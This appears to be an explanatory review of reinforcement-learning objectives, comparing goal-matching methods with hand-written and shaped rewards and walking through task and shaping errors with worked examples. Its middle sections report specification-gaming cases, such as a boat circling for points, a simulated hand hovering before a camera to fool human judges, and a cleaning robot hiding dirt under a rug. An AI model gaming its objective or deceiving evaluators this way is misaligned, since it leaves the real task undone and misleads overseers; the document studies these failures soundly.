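# Goal-matching objectives without hand-written rewards: effect on reward misspecification, and costs in exploration and stability

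## Reward functions, goals and state visitation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. Usually a designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step, and the agent learns to make the sum large. Some methods replace the hand-written reward with a goal supplied by the designer, such as the coordinates of every object once the job is finished. Training then pushes the agent to spend its time in states that match the goal. Researchers who develop these methods have argued that they avoid the mistakes designers make when writing rewards. How far this is true depends on the kind of mistake, and the methods have their own drawbacks in exploration and stability.

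### States, actions and return

In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) give a simulated robot arm the task of picking up a block and putting it in a bin. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes such a problem as a sequence of time steps. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward, a single real number, and enters a new state. For the arm, the state consists of the angles and speeds of the joints and the position of the block, and an action moves the gripper slightly and opens or closes its fingers. The policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the starting position until time runs out.

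The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps from now counts about 0.37 times as much as the same reward now. The block's starting position and the way objects slide and tip vary by chance, so training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes.

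Expected return ranks all possible policies from worst to best. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, stress that even a perfect learning algorithm is only as good as this ranking. If the designer would reject the top-ranked policy, better learning makes the result worse. Reward misspecification is this kind of mismatch between what the reward function ranks highest and what its designer wants.

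### The share of time spent in each state

Goal-matching methods start from a different description of behaviour. Instead of adding up rewards, they ask how the agent divides its time among the states. The state visitation distribution d_π gives the answer for a policy π:

d_π(s) = (1−γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s)

Here P(s_t = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t, and the sum runs over all steps from t = 0. The factor (1−γ) makes the shares add up to one. Many papers call the same quantity occupancy. For episodes with a fixed length of T steps, the undiscounted form is (1/T) Σ P(s_t = s), the expected number of visits to s divided by the number of steps.

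Suppose the arm gets the block into the bin at step 60 of a 150-step episode and leaves it there, and "block resting in the bin" counts as one state. The undiscounted share of that state is 90/150, or 0.6. The discounted share, which treats the episode as going on forever, is 0.99^60, or about 0.55. For a slower arm that needs 120 steps, the undiscounted share is 0.2 and the discounted share is about 0.30. Both shares are higher for the faster arm, but neither shows whether the block is in the bin at the end. An arm that keeps the block in the bin for 30 steps and then knocks it out has the same undiscounted share, 0.2, as the arm that delivers it at step 120.

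Reward and visitation are closely tied. Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, write out the standard identity. When the reward depends only on the state, it reads:

expected return = (1/(1−γ)) Σ d_π(s) r(s)

where this sum runs over the states. A reward function of this kind therefore scores a policy through its visitation distribution and nothing else. Put a reward of 1 on the goal state and 0 on every other state, and the expected return becomes the share of time at the goal, multiplied by a constant. Liu and colleagues state this equivalence openly. Their agent never receives a reward, and they define its objective as the highest possible occupancy of one goal state; in a world with separate, countable states, that objective has the same best policy as the 1-or-0 reward. So "without rewards" describes what the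 designer writes and what the algorithm reads. It does not mean that the agent pursues something no reward could express.

The goal is also a distribution, p_g, which assigns a probability to each state, and the agent's visitation distribution d_π is meant to match it. In the simplest case, a point goal, p_g puts all the probability on a single state (a Dirac distribution), such as one exact position of the block and gripper. A wider p_g could spread the probability over every resting place inside the bin. Methods measure the match between d_π and p_g with a divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ.

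Because real positions are continuous, the arm will never match a point goal exactly, so experimenters count any result within a set tolerance as a success. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) allowed 7 cm for a pushed or lifted box and 20 cm for a puck slid across a table. Their goals also included only the object's position, so the arm could finish in any posture. Liu and colleagues give the agent a whole goal observation and use the probability density at that point, but they also judge success by whether the arm came close enough.

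### Why a reward at the goal is hard to learn from

The 1-or-0 reward is a sparse reward, and it seems to suit the block task because it rewards only the outcome. A learning algorithm improves a policy by comparing better attempts with worse ones, so it can't improve the policy if every attempt receives zero. In Liu and colleagues' three robot-arm tasks, which include the bin task, an arm moving at random never succeeded in 75 million steps (600,000 episodes) per task.

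Andrychowicz and colleagues isolate the difficulty in a toy problem. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent gets −1 at every step until the row matches a target row. The reward is shifted by a constant, but it still indicates only whether the agent has reached the target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows. DQN, a standard algorithm at the time, solved the problem only up to 13 bits. They argue that rewarding the agent for visiting unfamiliar states would not help, because the space is too large to search however varied the visits are.

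Designers therefore add shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for behaviour they think leads towards success. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) did this in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, where a simulated arm picks up one Lego brick and stacks it on another, a task similar to the bin task. With only the sparse reward of 1 for a finished stack, and both bricks on the table at the start, the arm learned nothing. Adding a reward of 0.25 for having the brick at least 3 cm above the table taught it to grasp, but slowly. Another 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the brick made it learn to grasp sooner, but it still did not stack. It learned the whole task only after the researchers added two more terms that grew smoothly as the fingers approached the brick and as the brick approached its place.

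That looks like a success for shaping, though it took a lot of design effort, and simpler shaped rewards can fail completely. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried rewards based on the distance between object and target in their pushing, sliding and lifting tasks, but no version worked on any of the three. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all. They think this happened because a distance reward penalizes every clumsy push, so an arm that cannot yet push well scores best by leaving the box alone.

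Agents can also learn from sparse rewards without shaping. Popov and colleagues also started some episodes partway through successful attempts by a controller that could already do the task, and the sparse reward was then enough to learn the task. Andrychowicz and colleagues replayed failed attempts as though the state the agent reached had been the goal, which let DQN handle rows of up to 50 bits.

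### Task error and shaping error

A designer who adds shaping rewards specifies an outcome and gives guidance on how to reach it, and either can be wrong. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats badly designed shaping and a badly specified final outcome as separate problems. We need this distinction to judge what goal-matching methods can achieve.

A task error is a fault in how the outcome is stated. For example, the designer of the bin task might give a reward of 1 whenever the block's horizontal position is within the outline of the bin. An arm that grips the block and holds it above the bin would then collect the full reward. This reward uses no shaping. It fails because the designer forgot to require that the block lie on the bottom of the bin with the fingers open.

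A shaping error arises from rewards added to speed up learning, even when the outcome is specified correctly. Suppose the designer now gives a reward of 1 when the block comes to rest in the bin, which ends the episode, and adds 0.25 for each step in which the arm holds the block. Without discounting, an arm that grasps the block at step 40 and delivers it at step 60 receives 20 × 0.25 + 1 = 6. An arm that grasps it at step 40 and holds it until the episode ends at step 150 receives 110 × 0.25 = 27.5, so the reward function strongly favors holding the block over delivering it.

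Popov and colleagues had a very similar problem while designing their rewards. In one failure, the arm would not stack its brick because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. Their description is too short to tell whether holding the brick earned more reward over the whole episode or learning got stuck at the gap between the two rewards. The two look alike from outside, but only the first is misspecification in the strict sense; the second is a learning failure caused by a badly placed reward.

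In another failure reported by Popov and colleagues, the arm flipped the brick over instead of lifting it. Krakovna and colleagues use this case to illustrate a wrongly specified outcome, because the reward measured the height of the brick's bottom face, which rises when the brick is turned upside down. But a commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the post appeared as *Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity*, explains that this was a fixed shaping reward for grasping. Popov and colleagues likewise describe a grasping reward calculated from the wrong point on the brick, so in the stacking task the flip was a shaping error. They also trained the arm on grasping alone, where raising the brick was the entire task and the same faulty measurement would have been a task error. Whether the fault is a shaping error or a task error therefore depends on what the designer intended the reward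 to do, which cannot be determined from the formula alone.

There is a known safeguard against shaping errors. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that adding a shaping reward does not change which policies are best if the designer assigns each state a number, its potential, and sets the shaping reward for each move to the new state's potential minus the old state's. An arm that gains 0.3 by approaching the block loses 0.3 by backing away, so it gains nothing by going in circles. The paper also proves that any other form of shaping reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, however, most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics have used simpler, direct shaping rewards that lack this guarantee.

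The guarantee is only that shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, whatever that reward is. If the original rewards holding a block over the bin, shaping that meets the guarantee will help the arm learn to do that. The rule that Knox and colleagues draw from the standard textbooks, to specify how to measure outcomes and not how to achieve them, has a similar limit. A designer who follows it avoids shaping errors by writing no shaping rewards, but still has to measure the outcome correctly.

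### The claim and its status

In *f-Policy Gradients*, Agarwal, Stone and colleagues (2023) present f-PG, a method that trains a policy by reducing the divergence between its state visitation and a goal distribution. In the discussion, they write, "By circumventing rewards, f-PG can avoid issues that arise with reward misspecification". They cite Knox and colleagues but do not list the issues or argue the point further.

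The citation leaves the scope of the claim unclear. Knox and colleagues' checklist for finding faults in reward functions begins with unsafe shaping, but it also covers task errors, such as outcomes the designer forgot to include and rewards that conflict with what people plainly prefer. On a broad reading, f-PG would avoid all of these faults. A narrower reading, that f-PG avoids only the faults introduced by shaping, fits the rest of the *f-Policy Gradients* paper better. Agarwal and colleagues open with the complaint that added rewards may change the best policy, and they measure that change against an "original, true" reward, which in their setting is the sparse reward at the goal. They assume the goal is correct and are concerned with the rewards designers add to it.

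None of the f-PG experiments directly tests either reading. They were run in a gridworld, in several mazes and on a simulated arm that had to reach a point, to find out whether f-PG explores well enough, how it compares with rival methods, whether it scales and which divergence works best. The most relevant evidence comes from the mazes, where some of the shaping rewards tried did worse than the plain sparse reward. That is a reason to distrust shaping, but those rewards came from learned models and were not written by hand. The goal was also correct in every experiment, so a task error could not appear. The claim, which is hedged with "can" in the paper, is best read as a plausible remark about the method's design.

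The paper concedes that the method "is on-policy and poses an exploration challenge". An on-policy agent can learn only from data gathered by its current policy, or by one close to it, so old experience soon stops being useful. Shaping rewards help the agent find the goal, and a method that drops them needs another way to find it.

Two families of methods provide a goal-matching objective without a hand-written reward. Density-based matching, which includes f-PG, estimates the distribution of states the agent visits and changes the policy to bring that distribution closer to the goal distribution. Contrastive goal-reaching, which Liu and colleagues use, trains a model to distinguish states that followed an action from states drawn at random, then favours the actions the model rates most likely to lead to the goal.

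## How hand-written reward functions go wrong

The benefit of goal-matching methods depends on which errors designers make in practice. These methods avoid shaping errors because they don't use shaping rewards, but a task error can remain in the goal. Research on self-driving cars provides some detailed counts of these errors.

### Eight checks on driving rewards

Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading venues in robotics and machine learning. They studied ten more closely, and only one of these fully described its learning problem, including the reward function, discount factor, time step length and the conditions that end an episode. For the other nine, they had to write to the researchers.

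Knox and colleagues then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault in the reward function, while failing any of the last four is only a warning. The right-hand column sorts the checks by the kind of error each can reveal, which Knox and colleagues do not do.

| Check | What the designer looks for | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of behaving, with no guarantee that they leave the best policy alone | Shaping |
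| Wrong preference order | A higher return for an outcome that people agree is worse | Either |
| Wrong risk tolerance | A higher return for gambles that people would refuse | Mostly task |
| Learnable loophole | Unwanted behaviour that trained agents repeat because it raises their return | Either |
| Missing attribute | An outcome that people care about and the reward leaves out | Task |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms that measure the same outcome, so that it counts twice | Task |
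| Trial-and-error design | A reward that the designer adjusted until the agent learned well | Either |
| Incomplete description | Gaps in the published account of the problem | Neither, but gaps can hide both |

Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, and two more arguably did. The designers rewarded cars for staying near the middle of the lane, overtaking, keeping the wheel straight or not changing lanes. These habits are usually sensible, but each has exceptions. For example, a car that loses reward by changing lanes has a reason not to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers chosen for closer study, and none of those eight stated which part of its reward was shaping or discussed whether the shaping was safe. One team did acknowledge that its racing cars failed to take the best line because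 the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that never leaves its parking space with one that drives well and crashes halfway to its destination. Suppose a designer awards 10 points per km on a 10 km trip and subtracts 20 for a collision. The parked car scores 0 and the crashed car scores 50 − 20 = 30, so the crash ranks higher. This check was possible for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine also ranked the crash higher.

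A larger penalty can rank a crash below staying parked and still be far too small. With a penalty of 100, the crash scores −50. If p is the chance of a successful trip, driving and staying parked have the same expected score when 100p − 50(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 1/3. Driving would therefore score higher than staying parked even if almost two trips in three ended in a crash, which is one collision every 10 km. To require 10,000 km between collisions, the designer would have to raise the penalty to 100,000.

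Knox and colleagues made the corresponding calculation for the nine published reward functions and compared the results with rough estimates for human drivers. None of the nine required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Under the strictest, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as such a driver would still score better than a parked one. (One of the nine was written for a racing video game, where, as they point out, real-world standards do not apply.)

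A wrong balance between progress and safety may come from an attempt to help the agent learn, even though it looks like a task error because people care about both outcomes. For example, a car that cannot yet drive and loses 100,000 points per collision may learn never to move. A designer who lowers the penalty to prevent this is using it as a shaping reward. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can instead begin with a competent policy, or keep the correct penalty in the true reward and start training with a smaller one that grows towards it.

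Errors are easier to classify when the reward omits an outcome the designer wants. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, list nine driving papers whose rewards leave out passenger comfort. They also criticize the common use of one fixed penalty for every collision, which means a bump at low speed receives the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Both are task errors, and a designer could just as easily leave comfort out of a goal. They also criticize rewards for speed or distance travelled, because a car can collect these while driving away from its destination. If the designer wants the car to arrive and rewards speed to help it learn how to get there, this is a shaping error.

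These counts come from published research in one field, and where a paper does not separate shaping from the task, deciding what counts as shaping takes judgement. They still show that experienced researchers make both kinds of error, often in the same reward function.

### What experts do when they know the task

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they chose their rewards. All eight had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent learned to drive acceptably. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of this practice in a small simulated world where the true objective is known.

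The world is a grid with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the agent should spend as few of them hungry as possible. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. On each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The natural sparse reward is 1 for every step without hunger. A designer can instead assign a reward to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues generated 5,196 such reward functions and trained agents on all of them under different settings of one basic algorithm, Q-learning.

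When Booth and colleagues changed the discount factor or the learning rate, the new ranking of the reward functions was almost unrelated to the old one, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). They found much the same when they trained four algorithms on 107 expert-written reward functions. One of these reward functions worked well with the DDQN algorithm, with agents spending about 232,000 training steps without hunger, but with the A2C algorithm they spent 107.

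The experts were 30 people from four American research universities, mostly doctoral students, who had done research with reinforcement learning or taken a thorough course in it. Booth and colleagues told them the true objective and gave each an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, with a small bonus for the ten best agents. Any of the algorithms on offer could have learned the task from the sparse reward alone, yet 97% of the experts added shaping.

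Of the submitted reward functions, 53% failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one arrangement of food and water, the best policy under the expert's reward did worse on the true objective than the best policy under the sparse reward. Most of these faults were hard to spot. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the reward functions were sound, and many failed only when the two were as far apart as possible. Every expert had a correct statement of the task, so these are all shaping errors.

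Booth and colleagues attribute most of the failures to experts setting rewards by judging how good each state was, which they did in 83% of the sessions. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. These numbers rank the states reasonably, but the best policy under them is to drink forever. The agent maximizes the sum of rewards over 200 steps, and it can collect about 0.3 on nearly all of them by standing at the water and drinking. On the smaller of the study's two grids, the food can be nine steps away. The chance of getting there without becoming thirsty is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, and an agent that becomes thirsty on the way has to walk back at −1 per step. Another participant explained aloud that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would have this effect, and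 still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for it.

Booth and colleagues also studied the 22 experts who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was sound in the easy arrangement. They found that 15 of them (68%) had overfitted their reward, meaning that they had tuned it to one algorithm or its settings at the expense of others. The researchers trained three standard algorithms, other than the expert's own, on every reward the expert had tried. They counted the expert as overfitting if a discarded reward beat the final choice by a wide margin with at least one of the three. This test is easy to fail, so 68% may be too high. Overfitting also differs from misspecification, because a reward can rank policies correctly and still suit only one algorithm. For PPO and A2C, two of the four algorithms in the larger comparison, the best of the 107 reward functions was the plain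 sparse one. Those two algorithms gained nothing from shaping in a world this small, where an agent can find food and water by chance.

### Agents that exploit the reward

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective without achieving the intended outcome. A faulty reward does little harm while the agent is too weak to exploit it. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 cases of specification gaming by 2020. In the best-known case, from the boat-racing game Coast Runners, the designers added rewards for hitting green blocks along the course. The boat went in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly, and never finished the race. The error came from these added rewards, known as shaping rewards, and a reward only for finishing would have avoided it.

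Other failures would happen even without shaping. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which a flaw in the simulated physics made possible. In another experiment, the program learned its reward from human judgements instead of using a hand-written one. People watched a simulated hand through a camera and judged whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, and was rewarded for appearing to grasp the object without doing so.

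In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) systematically studied how often wrong rewards do harm, and when, which a list of striking cases cannot show. They used four simulations: cars on a highway, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each simulation, they fixed a true reward and trained agents on slightly wrong substitutes, nine in all. Four gave the right outcomes the wrong weights, four measured something different from the true reward, and one measured the right thing in only part of the road network. They also varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

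With five of the nine substitute rewards, larger networks earned more of the substitute reward and less of the true one. This happened with one of the four substitutes that used wrong weights and three of the four that measured something different, but these are too few cases to support a general rule. In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size, because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

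One of these abrupt falls occurred where cars join a highway from a ramp. The true objective was a short average commute, but the agents, which controlled some of the cars, were rewarded for a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged by slowing the traffic slightly. Those with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway could drive faster, but the stopped cars never completed their commute. Testing this reward only with a small network would not have revealed the problem.

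Checking that the substitute reward usually agrees with the true reward would not have helped much either. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation between the two in most cases, including some in which the agents did harm. They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing an agent's actions with those of a trusted policy, but each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

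In two of the five harmful cases, whether the result is harmful depends on whose wishes count. In the COVID-19 simulation, agents with larger networks imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because early restrictions are unpopular and the true reward included a penalty for political unpopularity. In the diabetes simulation, the substitute measured the patient's health risk, while the true reward measured the patient's expenses. The larger networks reduced the risk but used so much insulin that it cost more than the hospital visits it prevented, a trade many patients would accept. The highway results, which include three of the four abrupt falls, don't depend on whose wishes count.

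All nine substitutes are task errors, because each misstates the outcome or its weights. None was a shaping term added to speed up learning, so removing shaping would not have changed any of them.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Potential-based shaping, the known safeguard against shaping errors, keeps the reward. With discounting, the shaping reward for a move from state s to the next state s′ is as follows, where Φ(s) is the potential of s:

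F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Summing these rewards over an episode shows why the best policy stays the same, as *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* proves. After discounting, the first three steps contribute

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [γ²Φ(s_2) − γΦ(s_1)] + [γ³Φ(s_3) − γ²Φ(s_2)]

The terms in Φ(s_1) cancel, and so do the terms in Φ(s_2). After H steps only the two ends are left:

γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s_0)

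If the episode goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, γ^H shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s_0) remains. The agent does not choose its starting state, so shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount and does not change their ranking. The same cancellation applies from any later state s, where the value of every available action falls by Φ(s), so the best action does not change.

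Bonuses that aren't based on a potential can reward an agent for going round in circles. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, rewarding it for riding towards the goal but not penalizing it for riding away. It rode in circles near the starting point. Suppose every step has a reward of −1, and every step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. Three steps forward and three steps back then give a total reward of 3 × (3 − 1) − 3 × 1 = 3, so the rider can keep collecting reward by repeating the loop. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal (and there is no discounting), each step back subtracts 3, and the total reward for the loop is −6.

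Real training episodes end, and then the term γ^H Φ(s_H) does not vanish. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the last state depends on the policy, so this term can change which policy is best. Suppose the arm that should put a block in a bin gets a reward of 1 for delivery, with no discounting, and the potential is 2 while it holds the block and 0 otherwise. An arm that delivers the block gains 2 on grasping it, loses 2 on letting go and receives 1, for a total of 1. An arm still holding the block when time runs out keeps its 2, more than it would get for delivering the block. The standard solution, which Müller and Kudenko (2025) state in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, is to set the potential to zero in the last state of every episode, including episodes that run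 out of time. The arm that holds on then totals 0, and delivery is best again.

The drawback of this solution, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes, is that all episodes that miss the goal have the same return if the only reward is at the goal and the last potential is zero. An arm that drops the block on the rim of the bin gets the same total as one that never moves. An algorithm that compared only the totals of whole episodes would therefore learn nothing from such shaping. The arm still gains reward when it makes progress and loses it again later, but only an algorithm that learns from individual steps can use that timing. The paper does not set the last potential to zero, which gives up the guarantee.

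The formula does not guarantee fast learning either. Müller and Kudenko tried the ideal potential, the true value of each state under the best policy, on a 25-by-25 grid where the agent had to walk from one corner to the opposite one. The agent learned quickly when its initial estimates of the value of its actions were all 0 or all 0.01, but when they were all 1 or all −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. On a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that the potential form sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping, though its results depended much less on the size of the shaping terms.

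Modern systems often revise the guidance while the agent is learning, but the original proof assumes a fixed potential. Müller and Kudenko report that the best policy stays the same even if the potential changes over time, but the effect on learning is then harder to describe. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) considers it unresolved how the speed of these changes is related to the stability of learning.

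Still, a designer who uses the potential form with care can keep the reward function and avoid shaping errors. With that form, the boat could not gain by circling the same blocks, nor could the agent in the food-and-water grid gain by drinking forever. Goal-matching methods are therefore not the only way to avoid shaping errors, though they do spare the designer the work of inventing a potential.

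Task errors still lead to reward hacking in new experiments. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a cleaning robot on a 5-by-5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. A sensor supplied the reward by counting the cells that did not look dirty, and potential-based shaping guided the robot towards the dirt and the bin. The robot could carry dirt to the bin or hide it under a rug. After 500 episodes, it scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor but had delivered no dirt. A hand-coded policy that delivered the dirt instead of hiding it scored about the same, so the reward gave the robot no reason to choose the longer route.

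Osei then penalized the robot for covering dirt and for ending an episode with dirt it had picked up but not delivered. The retrained robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. It had also trained for longer (800 episodes) and learned partly from demonstrations of proper cleaning, so the penalty may not explain all of the change. The experiment was very small, with only one grid layout. The penalty also targeted two tricks that robots had already found, and a designer can only write this kind of penalty for an exploit they know about.

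## What a goal-matching objective asks the agent to do

Instead of writing a reward function, a designer who uses a goal-matching method chooses a goal distribution p_g and a measure of how far the agent's state visitation distribution d_π is from it. Both choices affect which policy is optimal. If the goal is a single exact state and the divergence is suitable, the optimal policy is the same as under the sparse reward. If the goal distribution spreads its probability over several states, the agent may in effect maximize an implicit reward, meaning a quantity that nobody wrote as a reward.

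### Ways to measure the mismatch

Most of these methods use an f-divergence. To define one, take a convex function f (its slope never decreases) with f(1) = 0. For two distributions P and Q over the same states, the standard form, which Zhang and Stadie also use, is

D_f(P‖Q) = Σ Q(s) f(P(s)/Q(s))

If P and Q are equal, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. Because f is convex, the divergence is never negative. In goal matching, P is d_π and Q is p_g.

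States where Q(s) = 0 need a separate rule because the ratio P(s)/Q(s) is undefined there. Let f′(∞) be the slope that f approaches as its argument grows without limit. Each of these states adds P(s) f′(∞) to the sum. If f′(∞) is infinite, the divergence is infinite whenever the agent spends any time in a state that has zero probability under the goal distribution.

Total variation uses f(u) = ½|u − 1|, which makes it half the sum of the differences |P(s) − Q(s)|. It is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn P into Q, and it is at most 1. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

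JS = ½ Σ P(s) log(P(s)/M(s)) + ½ Σ Q(s) log(Q(s)/M(s))

With natural logarithms, its maximum is log 2, or 0.693. Both measures reach their maximum when P and Q have no states in common.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence has two directions:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) log(P(s)/Q(s)), from f(u) = u log u

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(s) log(Q(s)/P(s)), from f(u) = −log u

The two directions of KL divergence penalize different failures. KL(d_π‖p_g) is large when the agent spends time in states that have little probability under the goal distribution, and KL(p_g‖d_π) is large when the agent neglects states that have substantial probability under it. If the goal distribution puts half its probability on each of two bins and the agent spends all its time in one, KL(d_π‖p_g) is only log 2 (about 0.693), while KL(p_g‖d_π) is infinite.

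Papers differ in which direction of the KL divergence they call "forward". Agarwal and colleagues use the name for KL(d_π‖p_g). Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, call the direction with the agent's distribution first "reverse", and *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) likewise uses "forward" for the direction with the target first. The f-PG paper is also internally inconsistent. Its general definition of an f-divergence weights by P and uses the ratio Q/P, but its table of divergences and its proofs use P/Q. Substituting f(u) = u log u from the table into the general definition gives KL(Q‖P), the opposite of what the table lists. The table and the proofs agree with the standard form above.

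The choice of direction should matter most when the agent cannot match the target exactly. In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) consider agents that learn from people who do a task in several ways. They recommend the direction with the agent first, arguing that copying any one way is often enough and that other divergences can lead the agent to blend them. For example, if half the demonstrators pass a tree on the left and half on the right, an agent that blends the two hits the tree.

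Ghasemipour and colleagues compared the two directions on four simulated robots and found that neither was consistently better. On the HalfCheetah robot with four demonstrations, the method with the agent first scored 8,043, the one with the expert first scored 7,924, and plain copying of the expert's actions scored −62. For these robots, matching the expert's distribution over states and actions mattered far more than the direction. But each robot's demonstrations came from a trained expert policy, so the test did not cover the case that worries Ke and colleagues.

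The Wasserstein distance is not an f-divergence, because it takes into account how far apart the states are. It is the smallest average distance over which one must carry probability to turn P into Q. For a point goal all the probability has to end up in one place, so the Wasserstein distance is simply the agent's average distance from the goal:

W = Σ d_π(s) × distance(s, goal)

Minimizing this objective is the same as maximizing a reward equal to the negative distance to the goal at every step. Agarwal and colleagues compared their method with AIM, which uses a Wasserstein distance measured in time steps.

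### Five policies in a corridor

A small example shows how much these measures can differ. A corridor has five cells in a row. The agent starts in cell 1, the goal is cell 5, and at each step the agent can stay or move to a neighbouring cell. An episode has ten states, including the first. The fastest policy visits cells 1 to 4 once each and spends the remaining six states at the goal, so d_π = (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6).

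| Policy | Share of time in cells 1 to 5 | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon | KL(p_g‖d_π) | KL(d_π‖p_g), smoothed | Wasserstein, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.164 | 0.511 | 0.639 | 1.0 |
| Arrive in the last state | 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.526 | 2.303 | 2.921 | 3.0 |
| Go to cell 4 and wait | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0 | 1 | 0.693 | infinite | 3.665 | 1.6 |
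| Wander evenly over cells 1 to 4 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 1 | 0.693 | infinite | 3.219 | 2.5 |
| Stay in cell 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.693 | infinite | 4.605 | 4.0 |

KL(d_π‖p_g) is infinite for all five policies when p_g is the exact point goal, because even the fastest policy visits cells where p_g is zero. The usual remedy is smoothing, which gives every non-goal state a small probability ε. The table uses ε = 0.01, so the four other cells get 0.01 each and cell 5 keeps 0.96. The smoothed divergence for the fastest policy is 4 × 0.1 × log(0.1/0.01) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.96) = 0.921 − 0.282 = 0.639.

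All the measures rank the fastest policy first. Total variation, Jensen-Shannon and KL(p_g‖d_π) give the same value to the three policies that never reach the goal, so using one of them gives an algorithm no signal about whether the agent is getting closer. The smoothed KL(d_π‖p_g) and the Wasserstein distance rank these three policies, but in different orders. The Wasserstein distance ranks waiting in cell 4 highest of the three, because that cell is one step short of the goal. The smoothed KL ranks wandering highest, because it depends only on how evenly the agent spreads its time and not on which cells are next to each other.

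A measure that rewards closeness can also rank a failure above a success. Waiting forever in cell 4 has a Wasserstein distance of 1.6, which is better than the 3.0 for reaching the goal in the last state. The sparse reward gives the opposite ranking, with returns of 0 and 1. The Wasserstein ranking does no harm if the agent finds the fastest policy, but it could if training ends with a worse one.

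### An exact point goal gives back the sparse reward

For a point goal, a short calculation shows what any f-divergence with a finite f′(∞) measures. Let p be the share of time the agent spends at the goal. The goal state has probability 1 under p_g, so it contributes f(p). Every other state has probability 0 and contributes its share of time multiplied by f′(∞), and these shares add up to 1 − p. Hence

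D_f(d_π‖p_g) = f(p) + f′(∞)(1 − p)

The divergence does not depend on how the agent divides the rest of its time, which explains the identical entries in the table. Its derivative with respect to p is f′(p) − f′(∞). Because f is convex, its slope at p cannot exceed its limiting slope at infinity, so the derivative is never positive and the divergence never rises with p.

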